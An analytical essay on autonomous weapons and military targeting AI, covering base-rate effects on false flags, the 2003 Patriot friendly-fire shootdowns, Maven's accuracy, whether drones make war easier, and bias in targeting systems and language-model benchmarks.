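Suppose 100 soldiers each have a 1% chance of misjudging a certain kind of scene, and their errors are independent. The expected number of mistakes is one, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. Now suppose 100 weapons share a classifier, and there is a 1% chance that it has a fault triggered by this kind of scene. The expected number of mistakes is still one, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 100, a difference that an average error rate does not show.

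The example exaggerates the contrast, since soldiers share training and habits, and copies of a weapon see a scene from different angles. A single update can also correct a shared fault in every copy. The damage the fault does before then depends on how quickly someone can intervene. Scharre compares the HARM, a missile that flies at a chosen radar for about four and a half minutes, with the Harpy, which can search for more than two and a half hours. Each can hit only one wrong target, but a reusable autonomous drone with the same fault could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition.

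### Why most flags can be wrong

Even software that performs as advertised can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose it scans 10,000 people in a town, 1% of whom are fighters, and it correctly flags 90% of the fighters but wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. It would flag 90 fighters and 495 civilians. The 5% is an average, and the rate may be higher for some groups.

| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
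|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

About 85% of the people flagged are civilians. The developer could still truthfully advertise this software as 95% accurate, because it classified 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate, because 9,900 of the 10,000 people are civilians.

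When real targets are a very small share of everything a target-recognition system examines, most of its flags can be wrong even if it flags only a small share of non-targets. If *b* is the share of real targets, called the *base rate*, *c* is the share of targets caught and *f* is the share of non-targets wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are correct is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose the software is looking for tanks in a desert. It examines 1,000 large objects, of which 300 are tanks, and again catches 90% of them. Few other things look like a tank, so it wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. That gives 270 correct flags and 7 wrong ones, so 2.5% of the flags are wrong. Most of the improvement over the town comes from the higher base rate, the share of objects that are real targets. With the town's 5% false-positive rate, 11% of the desert flags would be wrong. With the desert's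 1% rate, 52% of the town flags would still be wrong. For nine out of ten flags in the town to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about 10 of the 9,900 civilians.

In the desert case, the share of flags that are wrong rises as the battle goes well and fewer tanks remain. When only 10 tanks are left among the 700 other objects, the same software correctly flags 9 tanks and wrongly flags 7 other objects.

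Base rates also affect what a score means. Suppose half the objects in a test were launchers, and 83% of the objects that scored 0.83 were launchers. In a region where 1% of objects are launchers, fewer than 5% of the objects with that score would be launchers, even if launchers and lorries looked just as they did in the test.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system encountered far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. It was deployed to shoot down ballistic missiles, and batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, compared with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles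 and stopped at least eight, but they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, a former Pentagon head of testing said that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British.

In these failures, Patriot's software compared an object's flight path and other characteristics with a target profile made up of criteria that people had written. The failures did not involve a trained image classifier.

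Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs what happened. The descent matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The Patriot battery then sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its transponder had lost power without warning the crew. Separate, unencrypted codes might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded them.

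Scharre writes that the Patriot battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and that the crew approved the launch. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The British inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, but this means that the battery lacked its own communications link to headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

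**The F/A-18.** Commanders then ordered launchers to stay on standby so that someone could check again before a launch. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Hawley is an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and helped to study the shootdowns. In his account, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. An officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a launch. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot died.

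Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from this account. In it, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre then ordered two launches. Each site's report made the others more confident. But agreement between sensors is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, and these batteries used the same type of radar. Ding (2024) notes in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could create false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the second battery's report may have resulted from the same fault, in which case it did not independently confirm the first.

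The Defense Science Board found that the friend-or-foe system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. It also criticised weak communications between air-defence units and a largely automatic operating mode that suited heavy missile attacks better than skies with many friendly aircraft. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where there was far more traffic to confuse it, an example of distribution shift in a system with hand-written rules.

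Scharre treats the shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex, fast-moving systems. Ding attributes them more to how the Army and its contractor developed the software, because users found problems too late to change the design. Scharre's explanation fits the ghost tracks fairly well, but Ding's is a better fit for the Tornado shootdown, since operators and pilots already knew that Patriot had trouble identifying friendly aircraft.

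### How accurate is Maven?

Few accuracy figures for current targeting software are public. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* repeats the best-known comparison, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, against 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The numbers probably come from a Bloomberg feature of February 2024, which would make them at least two and a half years old, a long time in image recognition. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarises the feature's account of a 2020 exercise, in which soldiers from the same corps confirmed the software's choice of an old tank before the target was sent to a rocket launcher.

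Earlier figures for Maven seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% a week after combat trials began in the Middle East in late 2017, while a Lawfare review of Manson's book reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both could be true even of the same software, because "accuracy" may mean the share of all objects labelled correctly, while Lawfare's figure covers only the objects Maven flagged. The town example shows how far apart these two measures can be. The 60% figure is similarly ambiguous. If it means that Maven found 60% of the tanks, it does not count the lorries that Maven mistook for tanks.

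More recent reports give Maven's speed but not its accuracy. Adding language models raised its capacity from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media (2026). If 5% of targets were wrong in both cases, daily errors would rise from 50 to 250. The error rate would have to fall by four-fifths, to 1%, to keep errors at 50 a day.

### Do people do better, and could testing show it?

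Defenders of automation can fairly reply that people misidentify targets too. Analysts with 84% accuracy make errors 16% of the time. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* cites estimates that friendly fire can cause up to 20% of wartime casualties. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counts four US fighter jets lost to apparent friendly fire in that conflict. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the US military blamed the loss of an F-16 on "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft.

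These cases show that a human in the loop does not guarantee correct identification, but they do not measure how people perform without machines. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Times (2025). Modern warship crews identify aircraft largely through radar and software, so the mistake was not purely human. Machines also catch things people miss. In one live US raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, according to Lawfare.

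A fair comparison of soldiers and software would count their mistakes in the same situations. This is feasible for common conditions, such as tanks on open ground in daylight. If soldiers wrongly flag 1% of civilian vehicles and software 0.5%, an experiment with about 4,700 vehicles for each would probably detect the difference. Testing rare conditions this way is impractical. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as snow, smoke, dusk or refugees on the road, produce 1,024 combinations, and testing each one separately would take nearly five million vehicles for the soldiers and as many for the software. Testers avoid this by assuming that performance in one combination predicts performance in another, but that assumption fails under distribution shift.

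Very rare errors are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system errs with probability *p* on each independent observation, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* observations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that a system misidentifies friendly aircraft less than once per million observations, testers would therefore need about three million observations without an error. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft in 2003, so even a one-in-a-million error rate could have led to a shootdown.

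Tests also tend to be too predictable. Ding describes sea trials of Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, in which crews could work out the general direction, timing and type of the next threat. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of Patriot upgrades, especially when events departed from the test script. A real enemy will deliberately do things the testers did not plan for, and can study a weapon after its tests are finished.

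Nobody knows how often soldiers misidentify people in the same rare conditions, either. Armies investigate the loss of their own aircraft thoroughly, but they may never learn that someone they killed and recorded as a fighter was a civilian. Without that information, they can't tell whether a machine would have done better.

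## Do autonomous weapons make war easier to start and mass killing cheaper?

Autonomous weapons could do harm even if they always hit the intended target. Critics worry that leaders will go to war more readily if few of their own soldiers die, and that a small group could kill on a scale that used to require an army.

### If fewer soldiers die

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail that autonomous weapons make war easier to start. Dead soldiers create political resistance to a war, so a government that can send machines instead faces less of it. Invading a much weaker country becomes easier to justify to the public, and small clashes with an equal become more tempting. The argument applies even if the weapons obey the law and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, and it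 implies that the problem gets worse as the weapons improve.

Total deaths could then rise even as each war became less deadly. If autonomous weapons cut the deaths in a typical war by 40%, an increase of more than 67% in the number of wars would still raise the total. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that a country with no enemy soldiers to shoot at may turn to terrorism or assassination.

The critics' argument is strongest when only one side has the weapons, because leaders who expect heavy losses from the enemy's drones still have the usual reason to hesitate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for a ban, made a related point in the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He said officials often claim that these weapons keep their soldiers out of harm's way, which is true only if the enemy has none. He calls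 this mistake the "sole ownership fallacy".

### The evidence from piloted drones

No government has yet fought a war mainly with autonomous weapons. The closest evidence comes from remotely piloted drones, which also keep their crews out of danger.

This evidence supports the critics on small strikes. Between the attacks of September 2001 and 2016, the United States carried out more than 500 strikes outside battlefields. In slides for ISODARCO, an Italian school on arms control, the political scientist Sarah Kreps asked whether the United States would have sent special forces or crewed F-16s 500 times instead.

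Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, concluded that the effects of drones depend on the setting. Drones were useful against militants in places with weak air defences, such as Yemen, but would matter little in wars between states because they were slow, easy to shoot down and unable to hold territory. Surveillance drones might even prevent some border wars by making surprise attacks harder.

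In three experiments in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) told respondents that the weather had determined the choice between drones and troops, and support for the attack was no higher with drones. Earlier surveys had suggested that Americans support the use of force more when it involves drones, but people who read about a drone strike may also imagine a different mission from people who read about a ground raid. The experiments weaken the claim that voters are the reason for the lower threshold for using force, although they asked about one attack, so they can't show how support would change over years of casualties.

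Drones may also make each incident less dangerous. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested this pattern on seven teams, made up of 28 people with military experience, that each had to respond to the loss of a US reconnaissance aircraft. All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If aircraft type made no difference and three teams were going to choose strikes anyway, this exact split would have a 1 in 35 chance of occurring.

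Lin-Greenberg's later book, the subject of MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, concludes that drones make leaders willing to use force in more situations, but that the resulting confrontations often stay small. Whether drones lead to more wars depends on how many incidents they add and how likely each one is to escalate. If drones tripled the number of incidents but made each one a quarter as likely to grow into a war, there would be fewer wars. Nobody has good estimates of either effect.

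Piloted drones are a fair guide to the effects of autonomous weapons in missions that piloted drones can already carry out. A president who orders a strike on a militant in Yemen risks no pilot's life with either weapon, so replacing the remote pilot with software changes little. Piloted drones are a worse guide to wars in which remote control fails. Autonomous weapons can keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and they don't need a crew for each drone, so they could replace soldiers in much more of the fighting. Other governments may also react differently to autonomous weapons. According to a profile by Shulman, Lin-Greenberg found that security experts were more likely to retaliate when a rival's AI error had killed their troops than when a human analyst's error had.

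The 2016 forecast about wars between states is also out of date. Drones are still easy to stop, and up to three-quarters of some types never reach their targets, according to Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. But if a drone costs $500 and one in four gets through, each drone that reaches its target costs only $2,000. Choussat attributes 80% of the casualties in Ukraine to drone strikes. Horowitz and colleagues limited their forecast to the drones of the time and expected swarms, stealth and higher speeds to matter more.

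There is reasonable evidence that removing the crew makes small strikes more common, but very little that it makes invasions more common. Russia invaded Ukraine with soldiers and kept fighting through enormous losses, so casualties do not always restrain a government. A country also still has to send people to occupy another.

### One operator, thousands of weapons

Russell (2022) is mainly concerned about scale, and thinks both sides of the debate have paid too much attention to whether autonomous weapons can tell civilians from fighters. If every drone needs a pilot, a simultaneous attack with 10,000 drones takes about 10,000 people. Someone has to recruit and train them, and any of them might refuse or go to the police. Without pilots, one person could launch as many weapons as they could afford. Russell expects small autonomous drones to become "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass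 destruction".

Autonomous weapons can be selective, meaning that an attacker could choose victims by where they are or what they look like. Russell's examples are all the males aged 12 to 60 in a city, or all the members of an ethnic or religious group. A nuclear bomb kills indiscriminately and destroys the place it hits, which makes it useless for most purposes. Using one is also an obvious escalation, whereas an attacker with drones could go from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without any single step that forced other governments to act.

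In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about this. In the film, an arms executive shows off palm-sized drones that recognise faces, and unknown attackers then use them to kill members of Congress and students. Russell showed it to diplomats at the CCW, and millions of people watched it online.

Scharre, the former Pentagon official who studied the Patriot shootdowns, called the film *Slaughterbots* "very much science fiction" in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he objected to four of the film's assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could coordinate a huge attack.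 He thought even chicken wire would stop the drones in the film.

The doubt about mass production looks weaker than it did in 2017. Scharre himself told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 there were tens of thousands of drones on the front lines in Ukraine, but he said most were remotely controlled and they were not really cooperating with one another. According to Choussat, software usually takes over only for the last part of the attack, using an add-on module that costs about as much as the drone.

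Armies build these drones to attack soldiers and vehicles, and Choussat accepts that most countries have no motive to build drones for killing civilians. A weak state might still want them as a substitute for nuclear weapons. They would be easier to make than good battlefield drones, because attacking anyone in sight is a much simpler task than telling a camouflaged ally from an enemy. Such indiscriminate drones would lack the selectiveness that Russell emphasised. Choosing victims by ethnicity or age from a moving camera would produce many errors, though these might not deter someone planning mass murder.

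Defences against drones have worked better in Ukraine than the film suggested, but that may not last. The most important has been jamming, which blocks the pilot's signal, and a fully autonomous drone has no such signal to block. Nets and interceptors remain useful for protecting a barracks or a parliament, as Scharre argued, but Choussat doubts that any government could cover a whole city.

Price is the least convincing part of the terrorist scenario. Russell told the Lords that such weapons might eventually cost as little as a landmine, about £6 each, or £6 million for a million of them. A current small drone with a guidance module costs roughly $1,000, so a million would cost about $1 billion, which some governments could afford but hardly any armed group could.

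### Spread to armed groups

Armed groups already use drones on a small scale. Islamic State killed two Kurdish soldiers with one in October 2016. *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018) describes an attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones, and another on a Saudi tanker with three remote-controlled boats. Scharre expected such attacks to become larger and more autonomous, but not to reach the scale of mass destruction.

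Russell agrees that a group converting shop-bought drones in a workshop would gain little from autonomy, since human pilots are more effective at that scale. He fears instead that states will mass-produce the weapons and lose track of them, as happened with the AK-47. About 100 million of those rifles are now outside government control.

Bode and Watts (2023) counted at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. One of the best known is the Turkish Kargu, a drone about the size of a dinner plate. Russell says its maker originally advertised that it could use face recognition to attack people autonomously, but Turkey's ambassador has since denied that anyone claimed this. The dispute shows how hard it is to establish which weapons are autonomous, since their autonomy may depend on software that outsiders cannot inspect.

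Simmons-Edler and colleagues think restricting AI hardware and software would be futile because both have countless civilian uses. Russell also expects the software to spread, but argues that a treaty could ban the weapons themselves, because a factory making millions of them would be hard to hide. Although he and Scharre disagree about the film, their views on a ban are closer. Russell would accept a ban on small anti-personnel weapons as better than nothing. Scharre told Rodriguez that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people might be achievable, because they are less useful to armies than ones that attack tanks or ships.

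### Rulers who don't need willing soldiers

Horowitz and colleagues thought that domestic repression might be one of the most important uses of drones, and that researchers had neglected it. Dictators have often fallen because their troops would not fire on their fellow citizens. Clearing a capital of protesters might take 5,000 soldiers, and a ruler cannot be sure that all of them will obey. If 50 drone operators could do it, the ruler could pick the most loyal 50 and have them watched in one building. Autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people needed even further.

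Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, predicted in 2015 that authoritarian governments would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they do not trust their own people. Horowitz and colleagues reported that autocrats were especially likely to seek armed drones.

A ruler would still need technicians to maintain the weapons and police to make arrests, and any of them could go on strike or sabotage the machines. But refusing to repair a drone is a less direct way of stopping a massacre than refusing to shoot. This objection also applies to very accurate weapons, perhaps especially so, since a ruler could use them to kill protest leaders without enraging everyone else.

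### What armies are planning

*Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would be the military's 12th combatant command and would put scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plan to send the president a choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorize the command, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if no legislation passes. The command's mission covers "unmanned capabilities" in general, so many of its drones may be remotely piloted by humans.

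The Pentagon's earlier Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of drones within two years. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that China and Russia plan to begin automating their forces on a major scale between 2028 and 2030.

Hegseth compared cheap drones to the longbows with which an outnumbered English army defeated armoured French troops at Agincourt in 1415. The United States has spent millions of dollars shooting down Iranian drones that cost tens of thousands, and the new command is supposed to reverse that imbalance. An army with thousands of cheap weapons can lose most of them and keep fighting, so an enemy cannot expect to win by destroying a few expensive ships and aircraft. Few armies could train a pilot for every drone, so autonomy makes it practical to use that many. It can also keep pilots out of danger. The Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet that costs $2–5 million, is designed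 to fly beside crewed aircraft and take on their most dangerous tasks.

This case is most persuasive for a country defending its own territory. Scharre said that drones over the Ukrainian front make it hard for either side to gather troops for an assault without being seen, which favours the defender. Ukraine also sank or damaged several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with drone boats that cost a few tens of millions.

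It is less clear that autonomy saves soldiers' lives. The inventor of the Gatling gun, an early machine gun, thought it would save lives because armies would need fewer men, but Scharre notes that it made war much deadlier. Where machines do spare soldiers, they may also make war easier to start. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend keeping a significant human presence on the battlefield so that going to war remains politically difficult. A government that followed this advice would deliberately expose some of its soldiers to danger that machines could spare them, and would have to justify that to their families.

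## What is bias in a targeting system, and can it be removed?

Critics of military AI use the term "algorithmic bias" for errors that repeatedly affect the same people because of how they look, speak or live. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describe it as systemically skewed performance that treats people unjustifiably differently depending on characteristics such as race, gender or class. A false missile track caused by radar interference is a different kind of error, because it can occur no matter who is flying nearby.

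### Bias and ordinary error

Engineers also use the word neutrally. A self-driving car that learned from London streets has a bias towards London, and a weapon built to attack one type of tank has a deliberate bias towards that tank. Delegates to the CCW have argued over whether bias is always unwanted or unintended, and governments had not agreed on a definition when Blanchard and Bruun wrote. But the governments that raise the subject share a worry that military AI will reproduce existing inequalities.

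Under Blanchard and Bruun's definition, a classifier that misses launchers in snow is unreliable but not biased, because the error depends on the weather. A similar classifier used to identify fighters could learn to associate bulky clothing with hidden weapons. In a mountain district where everyone wears heavy cloaks, it would then flag civilians far more often than on the plains. Distribution shift causes both failures, but in the second case one community bears most of the errors.

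A year later, SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* limited the term "bias" to unintentional skew. This definition excludes important cases such as an army deliberately instructing its software to treat all young men as fighters. That instruction would be a targeting policy rather than a bias, no matter how many civilians the software flagged.

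### Where it comes from

Both SIPRI papers name three sources of bias: society, the choices developers make, and the way an armed force uses the system.

Accurate data can still carry a bias from society. Suppose equal numbers of fighters live in two valleys, and an army flies four times as many surveillance missions over the eastern one. It finds 40 fighters there and 10 in the western valley. Every record is correct, but software that learns from these records will treat living in the eastern valley as a sign of being a fighter, and will flag more civilians there. The army may then fly even more missions over that valley and find more fighters, which seems to confirm the pattern. Deleting addresses from the data may not help, because dialect or a daily driving route can reveal where someone lives.

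The assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are fighters is much older than AI. Blanchard and Bruun point to research on its role in drone strikes and counterinsurgency. If analysts have worked on that assumption for years, their files will contain many young men labelled "fighter" on little other evidence. A classifier trained on those labels will repeat the assumption.

Developers add their own assumptions when they choose proxies, which are easily measured features that stand in for something harder to measure. They need proxies most where fighters wear no uniform. Bruun and Bo, summarising their SIPRI report, give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. Another system might classify groups of armed men as targets in a region where men carry rifles to hunt or celebrate.

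Phone contacts are a similar proxy. A system could score people by how many suspected fighters are in their contacts, but a doctor, a taxi driver or a cousin may have as many as an actual fighter does. The false positives would then cluster in certain jobs and families. If the system also searches transcripts of intercepted calls, a speech model trained on little of a minority dialect will make more mistakes in transcribing it, and some of those mistakes will produce words that trigger an alert.

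People with disabilities face a particular risk because training data seldom includes them. SIPRI warns that software may classify shouting or a failure to respond as hostile when the person has a sensory or intellectual impairment. A classifier trained without examples of crutches could also misclassify a crutch seen from above as a rifle.

Bias can appear during use even if the original data was good. War changes the population, and SIPRI cites figures showing that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict. Users can introduce bias too. If officers approve most flags from one ethnic district and reject most from another, and engineers retrain the software on those decisions, the next version's scores will reflect the officers' prejudice. Automation bias makes people less likely to notice the problem.

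A targeting system can also endanger people it never marks as targets. Software that estimates how many civilians are near a target may overlook some of them, for example because it counts active phones and some families have none. Those families are then at greater risk.

### What an average hides

In the earlier town example about base rates, the software wrongly flagged 5% of civilians. Now suppose that figure is an average over two districts. Each has 10,000 people, of whom 1% are fighters, and the software flags 90% of the fighters. It wrongly flags 2% of civilians in the northern district and 8% in the southern one, where people speak a different dialect.

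| | North | South | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 9,900 | 9,900 | 19,800 |
| Civilians flagged | 198 | 792 | 990 |
| Share of civilians flagged | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Fighters flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 10% | 15% |

Suppose a targeting system wrongly flags 2% of civilians in the north and 8% in the south. If the developer tests it on equal numbers from each region, they can truthfully report a 5% false-positive rate, even though a southern civilian is four times as likely to be flagged as a northern one. The reported rate would be lower still if the test under-represented the south, falling to 2.6% with nine northern civilians for every southern one.

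A test with about 200 known civilians from each district would probably detect a gap this large. But it is hard to know who is a civilian, since an army may record civilians it has killed as fighters. If engineers retrain the software on those records, they will teach it that flagging those civilians was correct.

Closing the gap also does not necessarily protect anyone. Engineers could equalise the two districts' rates by letting the northern rate rise to 8%, which would flag 594 more civilians there without reducing the number flagged in the south.

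### Why fairness measures conflict

Because the two districts have the same base rate, engineers could in principle remove the unfairness by training the software on enough examples of southern speech for it to perform equally well in both. Equal performance is harder to achieve when base rates differ.

Suppose the software now has the same error rates everywhere, catching 90% of fighters and wrongly flagging 5% of civilians. In a quiet town of 10,000 where 1% of people are fighters, a flag is right 15% of the time, as in the earlier example. In a contested town of the same size where 10% are fighters, the software flags 900 fighters and 450 civilians, so a flag is right 67% of the time. Civilians in the two towns run the same risk of a false flag, but a flagged person in the quiet town is much more likely to be a civilian.

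Engineers could try to make flags equally reliable instead. For 67% of flags in the quiet town to be correct while the software still catches 90 fighters, it could wrongly flag only 45 civilians, or about 0.45% of those in the town. The false-flag rate in the contested town would still be 5%, so a civilian there would be 11 times as likely to be flagged as one in the quiet town.

The conflict follows from the formula for the share of correct flags. Let *b* be the base rate, *c* the share of fighters caught, *f* the share of civilians wrongly flagged and *v* the share of flags that are correct. Rearranging the formula gives:

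*f* = *c* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*

If two towns have different proportions of combatants, targeting software that catches the same share of combatants in each, and is right about the same share of the people it flags, must wrongly flag a different share of civilians in each. The exceptions are software that never flags a civilian and software that catches no combatants.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for systems that give scores. They considered three requirements. A score should correspond to the same probability in every group, real positives should have the same average score in every group, and so should real negatives. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

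Both papers responded to a dispute about software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The software's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, imperfect software could not easily treat them equally on both measures.

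A civilian has most reason to care about the chance of being wrongly flagged, while an officer deciding on a strike needs to know how likely a particular flag is to be right. Military buyers therefore have to say which measure they want to equalise, and officers need to know the local base rate to interpret a flag. That base rate may be unreliable. In the example of the two valleys, the army's records would show four times as many fighters in the east even though the true numbers were equal.

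### What researchers have measured

There are few, if any, public audits of fielded targeting systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether a gap like 2% against 8% is realistic. SIPRI blames company secrecy and the difficulty of interpreting machine-learning systems. Secrecy is the better explanation, because an auditor can compare error rates between groups using only the system's outputs and the correct answers, without understanding how the model works. Some officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many governments insist on the same.

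Face recognition has a longer public record. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 face-matching algorithms and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference. Tests published in late 2025 found that a face-search tool used by British police, when set to a low threshold, produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

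These results show that large gaps can persist in commercial products for years, and that a gap may depend on the threshold. They do not measure error rates on images from a drone's camera, which captures people from other angles and at much lower resolution.

Most of the recent military research tests language models, which some armed forces use to summarise intelligence and draft plans. These tests look for bias between countries or regions rather than between groups of civilians.

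The cleanest test for bias changes only the countries. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of prompts describing the same violation of international law, with the aggressor and the victim swapped. For example, one prompt might describe Russia attacking Ukraine in a fictional town, and the other Ukraine attacking Russia in a town with the same name. The models had to classify the act, rate its severity or defend one side. Another language model then scored, from 0 to 15, how differently each model had treated the two versions.

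Across 5,600 pairs, every model was less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about fictional or uncontested pairs. The difference ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.1 for Qwen3.5-122B. Some of it arose because models rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries, as Qwen3.5-122B did in 22% of the pairs involving rivals. The scores barely changed when the researchers hid the countries' names from the scoring model, so bias in that model probably does not explain the result.

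Language models also give different answers when a prompt is reworded. Abboud and colleagues measured this effect and found that, beyond it, swapping the countries added 1.24 points for rivals and 0.57 for control pairs. The bias is real but moderate. The models were analysing law, not choosing targets, but a summary that calls one country's attack an "invasion" and another's a "security operation" could influence the officer who reads it.

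Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, asked seven models from 2024 for foreign policy advice. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, and the researchers inserted different countries to produce more than 66,000 questions. In one scenario, a government had to either accept an unfavourable border treaty or send troops into the disputed area. When the models had to recommend for or against using force, three recommended it to the United States and Britain more than half the time. None did so for China, Russia or India.

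The gap remained when Jensen and colleagues kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared. But the questions have no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the models were too aggressive on behalf of the United States or too cautious on behalf of China, or which side the bias would harm. An American commander who followed such advice might start a war that a Chinese commander using the same model would avoid.

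Comparing a model with the historical record gives a clearer standard. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) used 722 records of the UN Security Council to test four smaller or older models. It concluded that the models generally leaned against China and Russia and towards Britain, France and the United States. In one test, the models voted as each permanent member on 66 failed draft resolutions. All four made the three Western members more supportive of the drafts than they had been. Only GPT-4o-mini made China and Russia much more opposed to the drafts than they had been. The other three models made China slightly too supportive and were close to the record for Russia.

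Another of their tests is harder to interpret. The researchers took resolutions that had passed, told the models that a veto had blocked each one, and asked who had cast it. Mistral's model named Russia almost nine times in ten. Choi and colleagues treat this as bias because no permanent member had voted against any of these resolutions. But Russia does use its veto often, and a human forecaster with no other information might well give the same answer. An analyst predicting what Russia will do needs to consider its past behaviour, but a civilian in a district full of fighters has good reason to object when software makes the same kind of inference about people.

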